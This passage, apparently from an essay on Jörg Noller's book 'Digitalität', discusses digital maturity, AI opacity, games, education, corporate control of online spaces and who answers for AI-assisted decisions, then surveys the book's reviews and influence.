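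Sybille Krämer raises another difficulty in the 2023 conversation when she asks how people can have an enlightened relation to a machine that remains a black box. She says she is still looking for an answer. She thinks nobody can fully uncover the inner structure of large language models, and that enlightenment therefore has to include attention to what people can't know. Gabriele Gramelsberger is more hopeful because she thinks people can still understand the methods behind AI, though only as long as AI does not write its own algorithms.

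Noller claims in the 2024 paper on extended human agency that people can solve the problem of opacity only if they understand what AI does as representing and extending human interactions. Understanding AI this way might make it seem less mysterious, but a woman still won't learn from it why a model rejected her loan application.

### Games, teaching and human nature

Zolles quotes a claim from page 79 that within digitality one can understand playing computer games "as a process of philosophizing". As he explains it, both activities give people "modal" self-knowledge, or knowledge about what is possible. A player who discovers that a gate opens only when two characters cooperate has explored a possibility, somewhat as a philosopher does with a thought experiment. Noller holds that digital enlightenment requires both critical reflection on virtual reality and practice in it (p. 80), and games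 offer that practice.

Games offer less of the reflection found in philosophy. Most players accept the designer's rules and look for a way to win, whereas a philosopher may ask whether the rules make sense. Players who rewrite a game's code or argue about what counts as cheating come closer to philosophy. Zolles suggests that Noller could also have drawn on the artistic avant-gardes, whose techniques followed a similar logic decades earlier. The book's chapter on aesthetics also discusses games, along with generative AI and NFTs (tokens that record who owns a digital item), but Bös says it does so mostly through rhetorical questions.

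Bös expected more from the chapter on education, because Noller had been teaching partly online long before the pandemic. Its main proposal concerns hypertext (text with links to other texts), which lets students give and ask for reasons anywhere and at any time. Bös finds this generic. He would have liked a discussion of how to combine live sessions with work students do in their own time, and adds that the book came too early to deal with essays written by language models.

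In the 2023 conversation, Krämer says that teachers can no longer tell whether students have used ChatGPT for their essays, and suggests that oral examinations might become more important. Generated essays are also a good test of the book's idea of maturity. A student who posts one in the seminar's forum has contributed to the seminar, and the others may even learn from discussing it. But she has let something else do her thinking, which is close to what Kant meant by immaturity.

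The last chapter, on anthropology, is less than two and a half pages long. In it, Noller rejects the view that new technology threatens people's sense of reality and describes the technology as another means of expressing human freedom. Bös complains that Noller doesn't say what follows from this. The claim is also hard to dispute, because almost anything people make, including a feed that keeps teenagers awake, expresses the freedom of whoever made it.

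### Who owns the space?

Bös points out that, for many people, giant corporations structure the internet. These corporations can lock data into proprietary formats or close an interface at will. He doubts that digitality appears to its users as an invitation to contribute. Someone who follows the virtual imperative on YouTube enlarges a place that belongs to Google, which can change the terms at any time. If she leaves in protest, she makes the space smaller and so seems to violate the imperative.

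Zolles adds that people's ability to act digitally and their willingness to take part depend on their social milieu. A nurse who works rotating shifts, with only an old phone, is less likely to edit encyclopedia articles than a professor on sabbatical, and perhaps nobody has ever asked for her opinion. If maturity means contribution, she counts as less mature than the professor, and calling her immaturity "self-incurred" blames her for it. Kant could assume that courage would help, but courage doesn't reopen an interface or shorten a shift. The philosopher Claudia Paganini, in the interview *KI* (2026), says that AI leads people into a "quasi self-chosen" immaturity. This seems a better description, because it allows that somebody else may have led them there.

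Noller calls his account "weakly normative" because it also offers a vision to work towards, and present inequality doesn't refute a vision. But the virtual imperative is a rule for how individuals should act now, and they don't control most of what would have to change. Zolles also wonders when understandable criticism of the media turns into resentment of the idea of a global society of equals, which Noller connects with the internet (p. 99). People who have never had an equal part in it have some reason to distrust the promise of equality.

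Noller pays more attention to this in his later work. In the 2023 conversation, he calls the use of digital media "double-edged". Digital media give people more options, which can increase their autonomy, but algorithms can also treat users paternalistically, and much of what digital media do happens out of sight. In the article on robots (dated 2022 but published in February 2024), he writes that AI may enhance or restrict freedom, depending on "thoughtful legislative rigor and cultural guidance". In the 2024 paper on extended human agency, he says that filter bubbles manipulate users mainly for economic reasons.

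In 2025, Noller goes further and discusses three critics of the idea that people and their technologies work together harmoniously:

- Aagaard calls this idea the "dogma of harmony". He points to deskilling and to "digital akrasia", in which people act against their own better judgement, as when someone who has decided to sleep keeps scrolling until two in the morning.
- Slaby rejects the picture of a user who deliberately picks up helpful resources. He describes a "mind invasion", in which social and technological surroundings shape people's feelings and actions from outside, sometimes in the interest of a company.
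- Haraldsen argues that digital technology brings "economic agency" into people's thinking. Writing and the art of memory served the goals of those who used them, whereas many digital systems pursue corporate interests that differ from their users' goals or even oppose them.

Noller largely accepts these points. He writes that AI systems often pursue goals on behalf of outside parties, and that priorities such as engagement or monetization may conflict with what users want. He is franker here than in anything Bös or Zolles report from the book, but he concedes the objection without answering it. He asks for inclusive training data, intelligible algorithms and transparency about what a system lets people do. Mostly, only the systems' owners can provide these, whether by choice or because lawmakers compel them. Noller doesn't explain why a company that profits from doing the opposite would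 comply, or what users should do until it does.

The concession also creates a problem for his own theory. Suppose a notebook rewrote its owner's shopping list to favour one supermarket. It would extend her memory, but also the supermarket's influence over her. Similarly, a recommendation system that works for advertisers extends human agency, but much of that agency is the advertisers'. Noller's phrase "extended human agency" fits such a system but doesn't distinguish the users' agency from the advertisers'.

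### Who answers for AI-assisted action?

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to flag suspicious claims. A clerk approves the list without reading it, and a widow wrongly loses her payment.

Luciano Floridi would count the system as an "artificial agent" capable of "mindless morality". It has no mind or free will, but it can be accountable for what it does, while only the people who created it are responsible. As Noller reports in the 2024 paper, Floridi compares them to parents, who share responsibility for how their child behaves but are not legally accountable once the child reaches a certain age. On this view, officials could treat the system as the source of the wrong and correct it or switch it off, without pretending it meant any harm.

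Noller objects that Floridi describes AI in terms of information when he should start from purposes. In the widow's case, the office wanted to reduce fraud, the developers turned this aim into something the system could calculate, and the training data may have contained the decisions of earlier clerks. For Noller, human responsibility therefore covers both the data, which should be as objective and neutral as possible, and the training, which must adequately represent human purposes. He denies that the machine is a moral agent, but he also thinks that looking only at the experts who build it is too narrow. Floridi's comparison with children arguably supports Noller, because children eventually set their own purposes, whereas the system still serves the office's.

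Popa reaches a similar conclusion in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but she grants that AI systems can be autonomous in the sense of identifying or pursuing goals. She argues that they still rely on human goals and values built into their design, and so cannot be morally responsible. If she is right, Noller can keep responsibility with humans even if cases like GLM-5.3 force him to give up the claim that AI pursues no ends of its own.

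In the 2025 paper, he spreads responsibility more widely, writing that it must concern "the human–AI ensemble" and cannot lie solely with the user or the designer, because it emerges from the whole ecology of interaction. Kropp and Renner, who write about automation in healthcare, go further and argue that we cannot attribute responsibility to discrete actors at all, human or digital, because it arises in the relations between them.

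The widow, however, needs somebody to restore her payment, and an ecology can't do that. Noller may only mean that people have to answer for how the whole ensemble works. The clerk would then answer for approving the list unread, the developers for how they built the system, and the office for relying on it. This fits the 2024 paper, in which he calls humans "ultimately responsible" for the purposes they set. If he means that the ensemble itself bears the responsibility, each of them could blame the others.

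His emphasis on purposes suggests a way to divide responsibility, though he doesn't propose it himself. Whoever sets a system's purpose could be the first to answer for what the system does to serve it. In the widow's case, that would be the office. For a feed that keeps people scrolling, it would be the company that made engagement the goal, and only then the users who kept scrolling.

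## How was the book received?

At least three scholars reviewed *Digitalität* in its first two years. Christian Zolles wrote for media educators, Gregor Bös for phenomenologists, and Jana Baum for academic philosophers in general. Zolles and Bös both think the book is worth reading and find the first half better than the second.

### The three reviews

Zolles reviewed the book in German in the last 2022 issue of *Medienimpulse*. He highly recommends it to people who teach about media, because Noller tries to make philosophy a leading discipline again. Zolles thinks philosophers should first clarify the concepts, then reflect on what has changed, and finally guide people on how to act. He welcomes that Noller begins by asking what digitality and virtuality are, which sets the discussion apart from the "nebulous" catchword "digitization".

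Zolles also approves of Noller's reply to postmodern doubts about reality (p. 28). Someone who believes that people no longer share any binding view of the world can still study what happens when somebody acts on the internet, because the action has effects. For instance, a seller and a buyer who disagree about nearly everything can still agree that the payment arrived.

Noller combines transcendental philosophy, phenomenology, ontology, anthropology, the study of games and several theories of symbols and media, and Zolles doubts that readers will want to accept this mixture so easily. He also finds parts of the second half less penetrating, which he attributes to the short format.

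Bös, then at KU Leuven, reviewed the book in English for *Phenomenological Reviews* in 2023. He compares it to a meal served in the wrong order, with the heaviest and best courses first and some later topics only as appetisers. He thinks the book is best where Noller distinguishes virtual reality from simulation, illusion and fiction. He has objections to the details but expects many readers to find the book useful. He thinks Noller's comparisons with life and money establish digitality as a subject for philosophers as well as engineers, but leaves open whether they support all the claims Noller bases on them.

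Zolles's overall verdict is friendly but modest. He thinks the book may be most useful for getting readers interested in new questions, and perhaps as an "antidote" for those used to a very technical approach. Noller was aiming higher, and Zolles quotes his goal of founding "a new philosophical paradigm" (p. 13).

Baum's review, in German, appeared on pages 150 to 152 of the first 2024 issue of *Philosophisches Jahrbuch*. According to a June announcement by her institute, the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, *Jana Baum reviews "Digitality" by Jörg Noller* (2024), she analyses the book's main theses, highlights its contribution to the philosophy of the digital world, and discusses what digital transformation means for human life. The announcement doesn't indicate whether she recommends the book, and an institute has little reason to dwell on objections when announcing a colleague's publication.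 The same issue of *Philosophisches Jahrbuch* (2024) has articles on Heidegger's late phenomenology of language and Rousseau's concept of self-love, so her review brought the book to philosophers who may have no special interest in technology.

### Who is the book for?

Zolles and Bös disagree most clearly about how accessible the book is. Zolles says Noller maps the new field from the ground up in a fairly accessible way. Bös agrees that Noller aims at a broad audience and keeps his arguments informal, but he finds a fair amount of jargon and many references to classical authors, from Aristotle to Wittgenstein. Most of these references are playful, and he often can't tell how seriously to take them.

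One of Bös's examples is Noller's claim that the internet is the "condition of possibility of mediality" (p. 65). In Kant, a condition of possibility is something without which a thing could not exist or occur. Taken literally, the claim implies that there were no media before the internet, which Noller can hardly mean, since he starts from McLuhan. If he means only that most media now depend on the internet, he could have said so without Kant's terminology. Bös expects the language of such sentences to irritate some readers, and he expects a very different group to be surprised that so little follows from them. He wonders whether there is an audience in between.

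The layout of *Digitalität* somewhat supports this worry. Its ten chapters take up fewer than a hundred pages, followed by ten pages of notes, eight of bibliography and an index of persons. That is a lot of scholarly apparatus for a newcomer, and a specialist who follows the notes will want longer arguments than a ten-page chapter allows.

Zolles may have had different newcomers in mind. A media educator who already knows McLuhan and Stalder could find the essay easy, even if someone who picked it up out of curiosity about chatbots would not.

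Bös's complaint about examples seems more serious. Noller sets aside the details of digital technology to concentrate on conceptual questions that will outlast them. Bös approves of this in principle, but he thinks it leaves the book short of examples, and he sometimes finds it surprisingly hard to tell whether Noller is describing present or future technology. That is awkward because, according to the publisher's description of *Digitalität*, Noller distances himself from speculation that turns digitization into utopian science fiction. Suppose he writes that AI has become part of human action. If readers can't tell whether he means a spelling checker or an assistant that nobody has built yet, they can't judge whether he has avoided such speculation.

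The dates of the reviews probably matter. Zolles last checked his web links on 14 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bös wrote after the release of GPT-4 the following March, and says he wrote his review "unaided". By then, readers could take a sentence about machines that take part in human thinking as a description of the present, though it would have sounded like a forecast a year earlier. Noller presumably left out examples so that the book would not date quickly. But readers can easily discount a dated example, and without examples a general claim becomes ambiguous when the technology changes.

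Both reviewers see a weakness in the book's treatment of hypertext. Zolles says Noller covers it less deeply than other topics, and Bös finds his proposal for using it in teaching too general. The reviewers had different interests and wrote for different readers, so the weakness is probably in the book and not just in one reviewer's expectations.

However, the reviewers' standpoints do not fully explain their differences. Bös asks how a philosophy teacher could use the chapter on education, though one would expect Zolles, who writes for media educators, to judge it more strictly. Zolles seems to want concepts that help teachers understand the world their students live in. Both could be right, because the book could be good background reading for teachers but poor teaching material. A teacher might finish it with a much clearer idea of virtual reality and still not know how to run an online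 seminar.

Bös also mentions two editorial slips. A quotation from Douglas Engelbart is unreadable because it has lost all its punctuation (p. 52), and the word for "interaction" is misspelled repeatedly (pp. 90 and 93). He says readers could mistake the misspelling for a neologism, which is plausible because the book introduces the terms "ubipresence" and "interobjectivity".

### The missing traditions

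Both reviewers think Noller leaves out people who have worked on similar problems, but they name different people. Zolles observes that Noller argues "quite classically" from McLuhan, and suggests drawing on Régis Debray and Frank Hartmann to add some historical depth. Debray, a French writer, founded "mediology", the study of how ideas depend on the material means and institutions that pass them on. For example, he connects the rise of socialism with printers, newspapers and schools. Zolles says that Hartmann, a media philosopher, builds on Debray's approach and reaches convincing conclusions about the present.

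Where Noller sets technology aside, Debray would look at who maintains the equipment and which institutions depend on it, because he thinks these help explain which ideas survive. The two approaches could still be compatible, since money may keep its role when it moves from paper to servers, even though the move gives banks more power over it. But Noller would have to discuss that power, and a history of earlier media would have given him plenty of material.

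Zolles also notes that the book leaves out the artistic avant-gardes, which raise a similar question about novelty. He gives no examples, but Tristan Tzara's 1920 instructions for making a Dadaist poem would fit. Tzara told readers to cut the words out of a newspaper article, shake them in a bag and copy them down in the order they came out. This turns a receiver into a maker, much as transsubjectivity is supposed to do, but without a computer. Noller could reply that few people ever made such poems, while huge numbers of people now post and edit every day. That is a good reply, but it makes the novelty a matter of scale, and one would expect more than that from a new layer of reality.

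Bös finds the phenomenological debates about technology missing from the book, including those among postphenomenologists, who follow Don Ihde in studying how particular technologies shape experience. At the end of the review, Bös writes that phenomenologists could still describe digital life, and should do so "in small change" and not in large notes. The phrase alludes to a story about Husserl, who is said to have asked for small change when students offered him grand theses.

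A description of concrete experience might begin with someone waiting for a reply while her phone shows that her friend is typing. He is absent and silent, but she can see that he is occupied with her. Then the typing sign disappears, no message comes, and she wonders what he decided not to say. The term "ubipresence" covers the fact that the two can reach each other from anywhere, but not what is peculiar about this kind of presence, which is where a phenomenologist would want to start.

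Noller has since filled some of this gap. He discusses both Husserl and Ihde in his 2024 paper on extended human agency, and the subtitle of his 2024 survey of recent literature includes the word "phenomenology". He may have been planning this before he saw any review.

The short format and broad audience are fair excuses for such gaps in an introduction, but weaker ones in a book meant to found a new paradigm, because readers can judge whether an approach is new only if the author compares it with earlier work. A page on Debray or Ihde would have taken little space.

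### Has anyone built on it?

If the book has influenced other philosophers, we would expect some of them to cite it to use or dispute its claims. Zolles and Bös engage with its claims in their reviews, but any reviewer has to do that. Outside the reviews, Noller's own activity is easy to mistake for the book's influence.

The collection *Digitale Lebenswelt* is weaker evidence of the book's influence than its title, which repeats a phrase from Noller's subtitle, might suggest. According to its description, there are still only scattered philosophical approaches to the digital lifeworld, and the contributors set out to provide one. Noller's book may be one of these scattered attempts, but the editors evidently did not think it had established a field. One of the thirteen chapters, on how digital games stand between simulation, fiction and virtual reality, continues the book's best-received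 argument, but Noller wrote it himself, so it does not show that others took up the argument.

Other contributors approached the subject in their own ways. Markus Bohlmann opens the collection by asking what the digital lifeworld is. Christoph Durt traces the digitization of the lifeworld from "the mathematization of nature", a theme of Husserl's *Crisis*, to the "intelligent" manipulation of human experience. Anyone who knows Husserl can arrive at the phrase "digital lifeworld" without reading Noller, so its use alone is poor evidence of his influence.

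The handbook that Noller edits with Karoline Reinhardt shows how active he is as an organiser. According to the University of Passau, it has more than 30 contributions in seven sections, and the editors keep updating and expanding it online. Christian Schröter writes on the "technological singularity" as a guiding idea from the past, Regina Müller gives a feminist perspective, and Reinhardt contributes four chapters. *Digitalisierungskritik* (Bohlmann 2025) covers criticism of digitization and lists Plato and Marx among its keywords. An editor influences a field by deciding which topics to include, and students may well learn the subject through this handbook. But contributors can write for it without accepting Noller's theory.

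In the acknowledgements of *Der Stachel des Digitalen* (Krämer 2025), Sybille Krämer thanks ten members of a working group on the philosophy of digitality, including Noller, Durt, Müller and Schröter, for prompting her to think about the subject. The group's work led to an online journal, *Philosophy & Digitality*, which Noller edits with Krämer and Gabriele Gramelsberger. Its first issue includes a conversation among the three editors that Geiger (2024) conducted and Noller translated into English. Krämer's thanks are good evidence that discussions with Noller and the others helped her, but they don't show that she took anything from his book. In the conversation, she disagrees with him about what "digital" means.

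The literature survey *Realität, Simulation und Virtualität* (Noller, 2024) is also Noller's own work. It sorts recent work on digital objects, virtual worlds and games by whether it concerns reality, simulation or virtuality. These distinctions are close to those in the book, but his use of them to classify other writers' work does not show that those writers adopted them.

A stronger hint comes from a 2023 book by another publisher, *Philosophie der Digitalität. Eine Kritik der politischen Technologie*. It has sections called "Categories of Digitality" and "Critique of Transsubjectivity". The second sounds like a reply to Noller, but German philosophers used the word "transsubjectivity" long before him. Paul Lorenzen, for example, made it a principle of ethics that people should go beyond their merely subjective wishes when they argue. The section also belongs to a chapter on digital masses,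 so it could be criticizing a theory of crowds. The headings are not enough to establish whether the book responds to Noller. Titles are even less help, because Zolles mistakenly lists Noller's essay as *Philosophie der Digitalität* and announces a further book by Noller under the same title.

Phenomenologists have begun to do what Bös asked for. In *Phänomenologie (in) der digitalen Welt*, Bedorf, Gerlek and Schneider (2024) introduce an issue of the journal *Phänomenologische Forschungen* on the digital world. They share Noller's subject, but they could have come to it through Husserl or their own everyday use of digital technology rather than through his book.
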